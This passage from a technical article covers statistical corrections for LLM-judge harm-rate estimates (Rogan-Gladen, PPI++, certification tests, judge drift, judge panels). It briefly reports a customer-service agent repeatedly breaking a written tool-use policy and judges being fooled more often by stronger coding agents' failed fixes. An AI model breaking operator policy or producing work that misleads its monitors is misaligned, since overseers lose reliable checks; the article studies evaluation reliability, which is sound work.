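where m is the number of labels, n the number of unlabelled outputs, d the share of outputs on which the judge and people disagree, and b the error in the raw score. In the running example d is 5.25% and b is 4.25 points. The margin is 3.4 points, which is better than Rogan-Gladen.

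Plain PPI is still less precise than ignoring the judge. Reporting the share of the 200 labelled responses that people marked as harmful would give a variance of t(1 − t)/m and a margin of 3.0 points. Plain PPI does worse because the judge makes 105 errors on the 2,000 responses, of which only 100 are harmful, so estimating how often the judge errs is at least as hard as estimating how often responses are harmful.

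### The weight in PPI++

Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, fixed this by adding a weight λ (lambda) that controls how much the judge influences the result:

PPI++ estimate = human average on labelled outputs + λ × (judge's average on unlabelled outputs − judge's average on labelled outputs)

Setting λ = 1 gives plain PPI, and setting λ = 0 gives the human average alone. In the sample above, the human average was 6%, and the judge's flag rate was 1.9 points higher on the labelled responses than on the others. This suggests that the labelled sample happened to contain more harm than usual. Plain PPI subtracts all 1.9 points, as if every extra flag marked an extra harmful response. Only about half of the judge's flags are correct, so a smaller adjustment is better.

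The best weight follows from the variance:

variance = V(human)/m + λ² × V(judge) × (1/n + 1/m) − 2λ × C/m

Here V is the variance of a single label or verdict, and C is the covariance between the two, which is positive if the judge tends to flag what people mark as harmful. Setting the derivative with respect to λ to zero gives

λ = C / [V(judge) × (1 + m/n)]

For yes-or-no verdicts, C / V(judge) is the share of flagged responses that are harmful minus the share of unflagged responses that are harmful. In the running example, this is 48.6% − 0.6%, or 0.48. Dividing by 1 + 200/1,800 gives a weight of 0.43, so the PPI++ estimate from the sample is 6% − 0.43 × 1.9 points, or 5.2%. In practice, the evaluator must also estimate the weight from the data, and these 200 labels would give 0.52 instead of 0.43.

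With the best weight, the variance is

variance = t(1 − t)/m × [1 − ρ² × n/(n + m)]

where ρ² = J² × t(1 − t) / [r(1 − r)] is the squared correlation between verdicts and human labels. In the running example ρ² is 0.41 and the margin falls to 2.4 points.

The factor in square brackets is never more than 1, so a poor judge does little harm. Suppose the evaluator switches to a judge whose sensitivity and specificity are both 0.6, so that J is 0.2. The Rogan-Gladen margin from a random sample of 200 labels rises to about 36 points, because the formula divides by J. PPI++ sets the weight close to zero and has a margin of 3.0 points, the same as the margin from human labels alone.

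Judges that weak do occur. Fiedler measured eight values of J for two recent judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, and they ranged from 0.09 on biology answers to 0.67. He also cites earlier epidemiology work showing that a Rogan-Gladen estimate can have a larger average error than the raw score. That could happen in the running example with only 20 random labels, because the formula above gives the corrected figure a standard error of 5.9 points, while the raw score is wrong by 4.25.

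Angelopoulos and colleagues proved that PPI++ is at least as precise as human labels alone in large samples, and *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) restates the guarantee. Angelopoulos and colleagues also compared the methods by estimating the deforestation rate in the Amazon from 1,596 satellite images, some of them labelled. When most of the images had labels, plain PPI gave wider intervals than the labels alone, but the weight in PPI++ made its intervals narrower than either. The guarantee does not strictly cover small samples, where error in estimating the weight adds some noise.

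### What 200 labels buy under each method

Chen and colleagues also derive an estimator that is as precise as PPI++ in large samples and easier to compute. For yes-or-no verdicts it reduces to

estimate = r × (share harmful among labelled flagged outputs) + (1 − r) × (share harmful among labelled unflagged outputs)

The sample above gives 0.0925 × 11/22 + 0.9075 × 1/178 = 5.1%. This version also works when the evaluator samples flagged and unflagged responses separately for labeling. With 100 of each, the margin in the running example is 1.7 points. This split is close to the best possible one, which is about 82 flagged and 118 unflagged.

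The table compares the methods on the running example. The last column gives the number of randomly chosen human labels that would produce the same margin without a judge.

| Method | The 200 labelled responses | 95% margin (points) | Equivalent human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rogan-Gladen | 100 harmful, 100 harmless | 5.0 | 73 |
| Rogan-Gladen | 20 harmful, 180 harmless | 3.9 | 118 |
| Plain PPI | Random | 3.4 | 158 |
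| Human labels alone | Random | 3.0 | 200 |
| PPI++ | Random | 2.4 | 316 |
| Weighted shares | 100 flagged, 100 unflagged | 1.7 | 623 |

These margins apply to the model's long-run rate on requests of this kind, so they include the sampling error from the tester's 2,000 responses. The Rogan-Gladen rows assume that the calibration labels come from responses outside those 2,000.

Rogan-Gladen does badly because it uses the human labels only to estimate the judge's error rates. A random sample of 200 labels is also direct evidence of how common harm is, and the formula ignores that evidence. Chen and colleagues prove that, when the labeled responses are chosen at random and samples are large, plain PPI is always more precise than Rogan-Gladen unless the judge is perfect, and no standard estimator is more precise than PPI++ with the best weight. Rogan-Gladen's advantage is that its labels can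 come from a set with a different share of harmful responses, provided that the judge's error rates are the same there, which is risky to assume. *Hard or Mislabeled?*, a 2026 audit of an image benchmark, obtained estimates from 42% to 87% using error rates from other image sets, and 48% using error rates measured on the benchmark itself.

In simulations with 2,000 outputs, Chen and colleagues varied the true rate from 10% to 90% and the number of labels from 20 to 200. The intervals from PPI++ were typically 35% to 55% narrower than those from plain PPI. When the judge's sensitivity and specificity were both 0.6, Rogan-Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as those from PPI++. With only 20 labels, the Rogan-Gladen estimates were noticeably biased.

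They then used Chatbot Arena votes on Claude Opus 4 against three other models, with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges. Each comparison had 41 to 49 votes for calibration. The 90% intervals were 0.76 to 0.96 wide with Rogan-Gladen, 0.35 to 0.44 with plain PPI and 0.27 to 0.30 with PPI++. This ordering matches the theory, but using the judges seems to have saved no labels, because the standard formula gives an interval no wider than about 0.26 from 41 to 49 votes alone. Both judges predicted votes poorly, with estimated J values between 0.14 and 0.46, so their scores gave PPI++ little information beyond the votes.

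### When the sample contains few positives

All these margins rely on a normal approximation, which treats the estimate as equally likely to fall above or below the truth. This approximation fails when the labels include only a few positives. If 200 random labels contain 2 harmful responses, the standard 95% interval runs from −0.4% to 2.4%. If they contain none, it runs from 0% to 0%, which would imply certainty that the model never gives harmful responses.

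The Clopper-Pearson interval, which is computed from exact binomial probabilities, avoids this. It runs from 0.1% to 3.6% for 2 harmful responses in 200, and from 0% to 1.8% for 0 in 200.

The narrowest margin in the table is the most exposed to this problem. Only 10 of the 1,815 unflagged responses in the running example are harmful, so more than half of all samples of 100 would contain none. If the sample contains none, and 49 of the 100 sampled flagged responses are harmful, the estimate is 4.5% and the standard interval for these 2,000 responses runs from about 3.6% to 5.4%. That interval doesn't account for any harmful responses among the 1,715 unflagged ones that nobody has read.

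A safer interval takes four steps:

1. Compute a 97.5% Clopper-Pearson interval for the harmful share in each group. Here it is 38% to 60% for flagged responses and 0% to 4.3% for unflagged ones.
2. Multiply each limit by that group's share of all responses, 9.25% and 90.75%.
3. Add the two lower limits, and add the two upper limits.
4. Report the result as an interval with at least 95% coverage for these responses.

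The resulting interval, 3.5% to 9.5%, is much wider than the standard one, and nearly all of the difference comes from the unflagged group. An evaluator who has to rule out a high rate should therefore put most of the labels in that group.

Lee and colleagues add verdicts to the counts before applying the Rogan-Gladen correction: one correct and one incorrect verdict to each class of the calibration set, and about two positive and two negative verdicts to the judged outputs. They also shift the centre of the interval slightly. With 20 harmful and 180 harmless labels, these adjustments change the interval in the running example from 1.1–8.9% to 0.4–9.0%.

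For PPI++, Chen and colleagues compute the interval on the log-odds scale and convert it back, which keeps it between 0% and 100%. An estimate of 5% with a margin of 2.4 points becomes an interval from 3.1% to 8.0%. The conversion fails if the estimate is exactly zero, so an evaluator whose labels identify no harm needs exact limits.

### When a judge saves labels at all

An evaluator who can get human labels could always skip the judge, so a correction is worthwhile only if it gives a better estimate from the same number of labels. Lee and colleagues derive a condition for Rogan-Gladen. If sensitivity and specificity both equal q, and the number of judged outputs is unlimited, the method is more precise than random human labels alone when

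t(1 − t) ≥ q(1 − q) / (2q − 1)²

No true rate satisfies this if q is below about 0.85. With q = 0.90, the true rate has to be between 17% and 83%. The judge in the running example has unequal error rates, and the corresponding calculation shows that it starts to save labels at a true rate of 7.6%, so using it at 5% wastes labels.

PPI++ has no such threshold, but there is a limit to how far it can reduce the number of human labels needed. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) shows that even with unlimited judge verdicts, each human label can be worth at most 1/(1 − ρ²) labels used alone. It also proves that this number cannot exceed 2 if the judge is no more accurate than the model it grades. In that case, no unbiased correction can do more than double the effective size of the human sample.

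In a test of harm, the model's accuracy is the share of its responses that are harmless, and the judge's is the share of its verdicts that are right. If the judge is no more accurate than the model, it makes at least as many errors as there are harmful responses. The most informative judge under this premise flags every harmful response and an equal number of harmless ones. If t is the true share of harmful responses, this judge's raw score is 2t, and its squared correlation with the human labels is (1 − 2t) / (2 − 2t). That is always below one half, so adding the judge's verdicts makes each human label worth less than two labels used alone.

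The next table applies both results to judges whose sensitivity and specificity are equal. The last three columns show how many ordinary human labels one human label is worth when PPI++ combines it with unlimited judge verdicts.

| Sensitivity and specificity | Rogan-Gladen saves labels above a true rate of | PPI++, true rate 1% | PPI++, true rate 5% | PPI++, true rate 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
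| 0.90 | 17% | 1.07 | 1.3 | 2.1 |
| 0.95 | 6.3% | 1.2 | 1.8 | 3.7 |
| 0.99 | 1.0% | 1.96 | 5.6 | 17 |

A judge greatly reduces the number of human labels needed only when its error rate is well below the rate of harm. If a harm occurs once in a thousand responses, even a judge that is right 99% of the time improves very little on an estimate from a random sample of human labels.

With present judges, the premise usually holds in tests of ability when a developer releases a new best model, because the available judges are older or weaker. It often fails when a leading model grades a smaller one. Dorner and colleagues tested their limit on MMLU and MT-Bench and found savings above a factor of two only when the strongest models of the time judged much weaker ones. In a more recent study by Choi and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 5 was 84% accurate at checking GPT-5.5's exam answers, and about 80.5%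 of those answers were right, so the premise narrowly fails.

In safety tests, whether the limit applies depends more on how rare the harm is than on the judge's general ability. If 1% of responses are harmful, the limit applies to every judge that agrees with people on 99% of responses or fewer, which probably includes most judges in use today. It may not apply to jailbreak tests with high success rates. In Mu's data, the JailbreakBench judge made fewer errors (48) than there were successful jailbreaks (73), so the limit does not apply. The gain is still modest, because those counts imply that each label is worth at most 1.6 labels used without the judge.

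The proof also assumes that people label a random sample. Choosing which items to label based on the judge's verdicts avoids the limit. This is why 200 labels chosen this way could replace 623 random ones in the running example, even though the judge meets the proof's premise.

Once there are many judged outputs for each human label, judging more adds little precision. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (Divekar, 2026) combined 30 human labels with Claude 3 Sonnet's verdicts on 60,000 queries in a product-search task. PPI++ cut the standard error from 4.45 to 3.50 points, roughly the error that 48 human labels alone would have given. The verdicts cost $946, or roughly $50 for each human label saved. Judging only 3,000 queries, 100 for each human label, gave nearly the same precision and would have cost about $47 at the same price per query.

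### Limiting the error rates when labels are few

Chen and colleagues also consider maximum likelihood, which looks for the true rate, sensitivity and false-alarm rate that together make all the observed labels and verdicts most probable. In large samples it is exactly as precise as PPI++. With few labels, however, it can settle on implausible error rates. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, restrict the search to prevent this:

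1. Count how often the judge caught, missed, wrongly flagged and correctly passed the labelled outputs.
2. From these counts, compute a 75% credible interval for sensitivity and another for the false-alarm rate.
3. Find the most probable combination of the three quantities, allowing only error rates inside those intervals.

If a judge caught 9 of 10 harmful responses and flagged 10 of 190 harmless ones, the interval for its sensitivity would run from 71% to 94%, and the interval for its false-alarm rate from about 4% to 8%. More labels would narrow both intervals.

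The restriction reduces variance but can introduce bias, because each 75% interval will often miss the true value. Shen and colleagues show that when harm is rare, the bias comes mostly from the false-alarm rate. At a true rate of 5%, an error in the assumed false-alarm rate biases the estimate 19 times as much as an equal error in sensitivity.

They tested the method on toxic comments and on SafeRLHF, a set of model answers with safety labels. It reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with PPI++, mainly when labels were scarce. Squared error is inversely proportional to the number of labels, so this is like having up to about 10% more labels. Splitting the outputs by the judge's confidence and applying the method within each group gave a larger reduction, up to about 30%. Their theory covers fixed limits on the error rates, not intervals estimated from the same labels,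 so the evidence for the method comes from these experiments. PPI++ is a better choice for an evaluator who must defend an unbiased estimate.

### Certifying that a rate is below a limit

Sometimes the evaluator only needs to show that harm is rarer than some limit, for instance before a release. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, designed a test for this. It assumes that the model is unsafe, with a true rate at or above the limit, and certifies the model only if the judge's raw score would be improbably low under that assumption. The steps are:

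1. Estimate the judge's sensitivity and false-alarm rate from the labels.
2. Convert the limit L into the raw score that a model exactly at the limit would get: false-alarm rate + J × L.
3. Subtract a safety margin of 1.645 standard errors, which allows for uncertainty in the raw score and in both error rates.
4. Certify the model if its raw score is below the result.

The aim is to certify an unsafe model no more than 5% of the time. In the running example, with 20 harmful and 180 harmless labels, a 10% limit on the true rate converts to a raw score of 13.5%. Subtracting a margin of 2.9 points leaves 10.6%, so the model passes with its raw score of 9.25%. For an 8% limit, the raw score must be below 8.9%, so the model fails even though its true rate is 5%.

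The test inherits the weakness of Rogan-Gladen. Feng and colleagues prove that, in large samples, it is more likely than human labels alone to certify a safe model only if

J² > [L² × Se(1 − Se)/t + (1 − L)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/(1 − t)] / [t(1 − t)]

With a limit of 10%, the left side is 0.72 in the running example and the right side is 1.23, so the evaluator would do better to ignore the judge. Tests based on PPI were also usually more powerful in their experiments on toxic comments, hate speech and SafeRLHF. With PPI++, an estimate of 5% from 200 random labels would have a one-sided 95% upper confidence limit of about 7.4%, calculated on the log-odds scale, which is low enough to certify the model against a limit of 8%.

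Feng and colleagues accept some loss of power because their test makes the judge's error rates explicit, which helps an evaluator choose between judges. They advise choosing the judge on separate data, since picking the one that looks best on the calibration set would raise the risk of certifying an unsafe model. The test loses power because the error rates have to be estimated. If they were known exactly, it would outperform the PPI versions.

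The paper describes the 5% guarantee as valid for finite samples, but the theorem includes an error term that shrinks only as the samples grow. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that the approximation may be poor for rare failures or very small calibration sets, and suggest Clopper-Pearson limits as a remedy. With these limits, if people find no harm in 200 random responses, the one-sided 95% upper limit on the harm rate is 1.5%. To certify a rate below 0.1% from human labels alone, they would have to read about 3,000 responses and find no harm.

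## When a correction carries over to other models and later dates

Carefully labeling two hundred responses takes time and money, so evaluators want to reuse the labels. A developer may label one model's responses, correct that model's harm rate, and then apply the same correction to the next version, a competitor's model or next month's traffic. This works only if the conditions the correction depends on stay the same.

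### What each correction assumes

The Rogan-Gladen correction requires only that the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same, even if the share of harmful outputs changes. Plain PPI assumes that the judge's average error stays the same, but that error depends on the share of harmful outputs even when sensitivity and specificity are constant.

Suppose the developer labelled responses from an old version that was harmful 20% of the time, and safety training has since cut the rate to 5%. If the judge from the running example keeps the same error rates, its raw score was 2 points too high for the old version and is 4.25 points too high for the new one. With large samples, applying the old labels to the new raw score gives these estimates:

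| Correction | Estimate for the new version (true rate 5%) |
|---|---|
| None | 9.25% |
| Rogan-Gladen | 5.0% |
| Plain PPI | 7.25% |
| PPI++ | 9.9% |

PPI++ does worst because it starts from the 20% average of the old human labels, and its weight of 0.79 moves the estimate only part of the way down. Fiedler shows that a weight of 1/J would remove this bias but would also make PPI++ identical to Rogan-Gladen, so it would lose its advantage in precision.

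Lee and colleagues simulated the same kind of change, keeping the true rate at 50% in the test data and varying it from 25% to 75% in the calibration set. Of the five estimators they compared, only Rogan-Gladen stayed unbiased across that range. For the judge in their main simulations (sensitivity 0.9, specificity 0.7), plain PPI's estimate, calculated from the formulas, is 10 points too low when the calibration rate is 25% and 10 points too high when it is 75%.

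The simulation kept the judge's error rates fixed, but a new model usually differs from the old one in more than its harm rate. Suppose a judge wrongly flags 2% of short refusals and 20% of long harmless answers, whichever model wrote them. If one sixth of model A's harmless responses are long, the judge's false-alarm rate on A is 5% (a specificity of 0.95). If four ninths of model B's are long, its false-alarm rate on B is 10% (a specificity of 0.90). Neither correction accounts for this difference if the labels come only from A.

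### Two equally harmful models

Let A and B both be harmful 5% of the time, and let the judge's sensitivity be 0.90 on both. A's raw score is 9.25% and B's is 0.045 + 0.095, or 14.0%. Correcting B with A's error rates gives

(0.14 + 0.95 − 1) / 0.85 = 10.6%

while A's corrected rate is 5%. B now looks twice as harmful as A, whereas the raw scores made it look only one and a half times as harmful. Subtracting A's average error of 4.25 points, as plain PPI would, puts B at 9.75%, which is hardly better.

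Fiedler derives a formula for the error that comes from borrowed error rates. With t as B's true rate, Se as sensitivity and Sp as specificity, it is

error = [t × (Se on B − Se on A) + (1 − t) × (Sp on A − Sp on B)] / J on A

Here the error is 0.95 × 0.05 / 0.85, or 5.6 points. When harm is rare, the error depends almost entirely on the difference in specificity. A weak judge has a small J, so dividing by J makes the error larger still.

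A confidence interval doesn't reveal the problem. Both corrected rates use the same specificity estimate, which cancels when the evaluator subtracts one rate from the other, so the estimated difference is the difference in raw scores divided by J. With 2,000 responses from each model and 200 labels from A (20 harmful and 180 harmless), the 95% interval for the difference runs from about 3.1 to 8.1 points, even though the true difference is zero.

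### Fiedler's tests of shared calibration

Fiedler first simulated two models whose accuracy differed by 5 points, with a judge whose J was 0.05 higher on one than on the other. As the judge got worse, Rogan-Gladen intervals based on shared error rates missed the true value increasingly often. He then fixed J at 0.3 for the first model and widened the gap in J between the two. By the time that gap reached 0.3, the shared correction was more biased than the raw scores. PPI++ with labels from each model remained comparatively stable in both simulations.

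He also used real answers from Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions with known answers. Two judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, read the reasoning without the final choice and judged whether it led to the correct choice. A positive here is a correct answer. A random third of the questions served as the calibration set.

The shared correction used error rates from Qwen's answers for both models, as if Qwen were an established model with labels and Gemma 3 were a new model without them. PPI++ used the same total number of labels, split between the two models. Rogan-Gladen with separate error rates used twice as many. The table shows Gemma 3's accuracy minus Qwen's, in percentage points.

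| Subject and judge | True | Raw scores | Rogan-Gladen, shared | Rogan-Gladen, separate | PPI++, separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, Mistral Large | +0.3 | −4.6 | −8.9 | −3.7 | −0.9 |
| Maths, Gemma 4 | +0.3 | −3.8 | −5.7 | −0.8 | −0.8 |
| Biology, Mistral Large | +4.8 | −12.7 | −33.0 | −0.2 | +14.9 |
| Biology, Gemma 4 | +4.8 | −11.5 | −21.8 | −6.6 | +13.7 |
| Law, Mistral Large | +2.6 | +2.5 | +12.6 | −13.0 | +1.1 |
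| Law, Gemma 4 | +2.6 | −4.0 | −8.1 | −5.6 | +1.0 |
| Engineering, Mistral Large | +1.2 | +9.3 | +20.8 | −7.3 | +4.4 |
| Engineering, Gemma 4 | +1.2 | +1.2 | +2.9 | +2.3 | +5.5 |

In all eight rows, the shared correction is further from the truth than the raw scores. The worst case is biology with Mistral Large, where the true difference was +4.8 points and the estimate was −33.0, with a 95% interval from −49.3 to −19.4. Mistral Large accepted 98.8% of Qwen's correct answers but only 74.6% of Gemma 3's, and it accepted 60% to 65% of the wrong answers from each. Qwen's error rates didn't reflect how many of Gemma 3's correct answers were rejected, so the correction put Gemma 3's accuracy at 24.4% when it was really 76.6%. The formula for borrowed error rates accounts for about 46 points of that 52-point error.

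Using separate error rates for each model removes this bias, but Mistral Large's J on Gemma 3's biology answers was only 0.09. Dividing by such a small number gave an interval from −63.5 to +52.8 points.

PPI++ got the sign right because it used labels on Gemma 3's own answers. J was so low that PPI++ gave the judge a weight of only about 0.05 for Gemma 3, so the estimate was almost entirely the average of the human labels. The estimate was still too high, with an interval from 5.9 to 23.7 points that just excludes the true value. This was probably due to which questions were drawn for calibration. Gemma 3 may have done better on those questions than on the rest, and Qwen worse, and a judge this weak could not correct for that.

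Two details support that explanation. The overshoot was nearly the same with both judges, and using all the calibration labels instead of half barely changed the estimate (+14.2 with Mistral Large), because they all came from the same third of the questions. The result comes from a single random split, so it doesn't show that PPI++ generally overshoots.

### What Fiedler's diagnostics can detect

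Besides J for each model, Fiedler wants evaluators to report the difference in J between models, with a confidence interval. In biology, this difference gave a clear warning, because Mistral Large's J was 0.29 lower on Gemma 3 than on Qwen and the interval was far from zero. In maths, the interval included zero with both judges, but the shared correction still produced a clear but false deficit for Gemma 3. Fiedler therefore describes the diagnostics as warning signals that can't confirm a correction is valid.

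Comparing J between models can miss a problem because J combines two error rates. If the judge's sensitivity on model B in the example above were 0.95 instead of 0.90, J would be 0.85 on both models, but B's corrected rate would be 10.9%, even further from 5%. Comparing sensitivity and specificity separately is safer. In engineering, the interval for Mistral Large's difference in J included zero, but its specificity was clearly lower on Gemma 3 (0.64) than on Qwen (0.80), and the shared correction was off by almost 20 points. In maths, the same judge's sensitivity was clearly lower on Gemma 3. The separate comparison can also miss a problem, as it did with Gemma 4 judging maths, where neither error rate differed clearly but the shared correction still pointed the wrong way.

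The number of labels is a more serious problem for safety tests. With 200 random labels from each of the two models in the example, so few of the labelled responses would be harmful that the interval for the difference in J would extend about 0.27 on either side of the estimate, when the real difference is 0.05. Even for specificity alone, the margin would be 5.3 points on a real difference of 5. An interval that includes zero is therefore weak evidence that the models can safely share a correction.

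The check also requires labels from model B, which sharing was supposed to make unnecessary. Once the evaluator has them, PPI++ can use them directly. Sharing saves labels only if the evaluator finds that the judge's error rates are stable across a group of models and then relies on that stability for later tests.

### Successive versions and new tasks

In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, Jiapeng Li (2026) tested whether successive versions of one product are similar enough to share a correction. The study used 35 AI coding agents built on the same simple software framework with different models or settings. The agents tried to fix 250 real software bugs, and automated tests determined whether each fix worked. Before looking at any verdicts, Li chose 20 pairs of successive versions, such as GPT-5 and GPT-5.1. Three judges, Gemini 3.5 Flash, GPT-5 mini and GPT-6 Sol, received each bug report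 and the proposed fix.

Correcting the new version's score with error rates from the old version made the estimate of the improvement less accurate in 59 of 60 cases. The average error rose from 3.8 to 19.5 points. Part of this increase is noise, because the judges were weak (their median J was between 0.19 and 0.38) and the correction divides by J. But in simulations where the error rates did not depend on the agent, the same correction multiplied the error by only 1.7 on average, compared with 5.2 in the real data.

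The main reason seems to be that stronger agents' failed fixes look more convincing. On the same bugs, judges wrongly accepted failed fixes from the stronger half of the agents 21 to 26 percentage points more often than those from the weaker half. Error rates measured on an old version of an agent will therefore tend to understate how often the judge accepts a better version's failures.

Labelling outputs from both versions avoids this, but the judge's scores then add little precision. With 80 bugs labelled for both versions, the interval for the difference was 14.9 points wide using the labels alone and 14.2 using PPI++. Two versions mostly succeed and fail on the same tasks, so the judge has few differences to help measure.

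Some corrections carry over. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) fitted a calibration to GPT-4o's answers to 257 programming problems and tested whether it gave the right average for four variants. It did for GPT-4o with an expert prompt and with a terse one, but not for a version told to write faulty code or for GPT-4o-mini, which was also the judge. Including variants that failed the test made the estimation error two to three times larger. Reusing a correction for a new prompt on the same model is probably safer than reusing it for a new model, though two successes are not much evidence.

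In *GAUGE*, Bodhwani, Tran and Wei (2026) also found that recalibration did not carry over from one customer-service agent to another. They recommend rechecking the judge whenever the agent's configuration changes, instead of at fixed intervals.

Corrections can also fail when the task changes. In *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) adjusted judges' stated probabilities that an answer was correct, on eight tasks ranging from mathematics to summarisation. An adjustment fitted on a different task did harm in 34% of cases, compared with 9% for a simpler adjustment fitted on just 16 labels from the new task. They also prove that, without further assumptions, no method can guarantee calibrated probabilities on a new task from unlabelled outputs alone. The difference in accuracy between the old and new tasks was a poor guide to whether the old adjustment would work, because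 the same difference can occur whether it works perfectly or fails badly.

More verdicts from the judge cannot replace missing human evidence. *Human-Anchored Inference for Ranking New Models with Large Language Model Judges* (2026) places new models on a scale built from past human comparisons and proves that additional judge comparisons cannot remove the uncertainty in that scale.

### Would a less biased judge make sharing safer?

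If a judge reacts to length or style, its error rates will differ between models that write differently. Reducing that reaction should bring the error rates closer together and make a shared correction safer. In the example with short refusals and long harmless answers, suppose a new prompt cuts false alarms on the long answers from 20% to 4%. The false-alarm rate becomes 2.3% on A and 2.9% on B, and correcting B's score with A's new error rates gives 5.6% instead of 10.6%.

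An agent's habits can affect how a judge scores it, as customer-service conversations in Jiapeng Li's study show. The written policy prohibited agents from using a tool and replying to the customer in the same turn. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did this an average of 7.4 times per successful retail conversation, and GPT-4o 0.5 times. The benchmark checked only whether the database ended up in the right state, and it scored GPT-4o 9.0 points lower than Claude. GPT-6 Sol, which was asked to consider whether the agent had followed the policy, scored GPT-4o 17.8 points higher than Claude. When it rejected conversations that the benchmark counted as successful, it cited the rule in about a third of the Claude rejections and none of the GPT-4o ones. A prompt that asked only about the outcome might have removed much of this difference.

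Nobody seems to have tested whether reducing a judge's style or length bias makes a shared correction more accurate. The closest evidence is indirect. Jiapeng Li randomly varied whether judges saw the coding agent's closing message and found no detectable average effect on how often they accepted failed fixes. The shared correction affected a fourth judge, Claude Opus 5.5, less than the others. On the roughly 87% of outputs this judge graded before an outage, average error was 3.5 points in the raw comparison and 5.2 points with the shared correction. Choosing a different judge may therefore reduce the added error without eliminating it.

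Fixing the judge could also make it riskier to apply one model's correction to another. If an evaluator tunes the prompt on model A's outputs, false alarms on A might fall from 5% to 2% while those on B stay at 10%. Although the judge has improved, B's rate, corrected using A's error rates, rises from 10.6% to 13.6%. A proper test would measure both error rates on several models before and after the fix, and compare how inaccurate the borrowed corrections are.

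### Correcting by subgroup

An evaluator can estimate separate error rates for short and long responses instead of making the judge ignore length, then correct each group and average the results, weighted by group size. Lee and colleagues propose this but do not test it. In the example, if all the harmful responses are long, applying A's error rates for each length group to the same group in B brings B's estimate back to 5%. This works only if length accounts for the whole difference between the models, and each group needs enough labels of its own.

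CaLLM, introduced in *A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026), extends the idea to many overlapping groups of comparisons. It uses human preference labels to find groups where the judge's stated confidence that people will prefer the first of two answers is too high or too low, then adjusts that confidence. CaLLM can find the groups from a numerical representation of the two answers, or the evaluator can name them. Like a statistical correction, it leaves the judge itself unchanged, but it can reverse individual verdicts.

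The researchers tested it on five datasets against four other methods: averaging over both answer orders, interleaving the two answers in one prompt, a calibration method based on swapped orders (CalibraEval), and AlpacaEval's length control. They measured how far the judge's confidence differed from people's choices within groups defined by position, length or model family.

| Bias | Median reduction, CaLLM | Largest median reduction, other methods |
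|---|---|---|
| Position | 64% | 36% |
| Length | 60% | 22% |
| Model family | 46% | 31% |

CaLLM had the smallest error in 11 of 14 combinations of dataset and bias. The judge's accuracy rose by an average of 4.6 percentage points, and naming the groups reduced the remaining length error by about another third.

The comparison favours CaLLM because it learned from human labels on four fifths of each dataset, about 59,000 comparisons in the largest, whereas showing the judge both orders needs no labels. But CaLLM also beat ordinary calibration methods that used labels. It was much less effective with less data. Its position error was still 13.4% on MT-Bench, which has 709 comparisons, against 2.8% on the largest dataset. It would probably be even less effective for an evaluator with 200 labels.

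The evidence does not show that CaLLM carries over to new models. The researchers separated training and test data by prompt, but not by the model that wrote the answers. They warn that the method may not protect groups missing from the calibration data, and that its guarantees are weaker for rare groups. It handles only pairwise comparisons. One dataset consists of safety-related prompts, but the labels the study used record which answer was more helpful, not whether either was harmful.

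### When the judge itself changes

Even if the model under test stays the same, the judge may change because its provider updates it or a colleague edits the grading prompt. Suppose an update raises the judge's false-alarm rate in the running example from 5% to 7%. The raw score rises from 9.25% to 11.15%, and if we still correct with the old error rates, the estimated harm rate rises from 5% to 7.2%.

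Yitao Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, describes a way to tell a change in the judge from a change in the system it grades:

1. Before monitoring starts, set aside some outputs that people have scored, called anchors, and record the average gap between the judge's scores and theirs.
2. During monitoring, have the current judge regularly score a randomly chosen anchor again, and test whether the gap has changed.
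3. Run a separate test for falling scores on new outputs.
4. If only the new outputs trigger an alarm, attribute the change to the system. If the anchors trigger one first, or within a set number of outputs after the other alarm, attribute it to the judge.

The anchors and their human scores never change, so only a change in the judge can move the gap. The anchor test also keeps the total chance of a false alarm below a chosen level, here 10%, however often the team checks. An ordinary test repeated after every anchor score raised a false alarm in 75% of runs where nothing had changed.

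With 200 anchors and one re-scored for every five outputs, the method detected the replacement of Gemini 3.1 Pro by Gemini 3.5 Flash in all 60 runs on chatbot answers and 50 of 60 on summaries. Detection typically took about 500 outputs on chatbot answers. With 50 anchors and one re-scored for every 20 outputs, the method detected the change in only 4 of 60 runs on each dataset.

This replacement raised scores slightly, so it could not be mistaken for a drop in quality. A stricter grading prompt was a harder test because it lowered scores on new outputs too. With a window of 300 outputs, the method correctly attributed the change to the judge in 110 of 120 runs on chatbot answers and in all 120 on summaries. In half of those runs the system had also become worse, but the rule still reports only the judge change, so a team that gets this result needs to check the system again after dealing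 with the judge.

Jiapeng Li points out that fixed anchors also cannot detect judge errors that arise because a new model writes differently. If only the judge changes, the evaluator can re-estimate the judge's error rates from the existing human labels, but if the model being evaluated changes, people have to label some of the new model's outputs.

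## Combining several judges

Human labels for every new model are expensive, so many evaluators add more judges instead and let them vote. A vote removes mistakes that only one judge makes, but not mistakes that most of the judges share. Suppose three judges each wrongly flag 5% of harmless responses, like the judge in the running example. If they err independently, the chance that at least two of them flag the same harmless response is

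3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.7%

If the same responses fool all three judges, the majority's false-alarm rate is still 5%. Real panels fall between this case and fully independent mistakes. If four of each judge's five percentage points come from responses that fool every judge, and one comes from independent mistakes, the majority's false-alarm rate is about 4%.

### Choosing how many votes are enough

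The evaluator also has to decide how many judges must flag a response before it counts as harmful. The table assumes that 5% of responses are harmful and that three judges make independent errors, each with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95.

| Votes needed to flag | Sensitivity | False-alarm rate | Raw score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One (a veto) | 99.9% | 14.3% | 18.5% |
| Two (a majority) | 97.2% | 0.7% | 5.5% |
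| Three (unanimity) | 72.9% | 0.01% | 3.7% |

If the judges always made the same errors, all three rules would give 9.25%.

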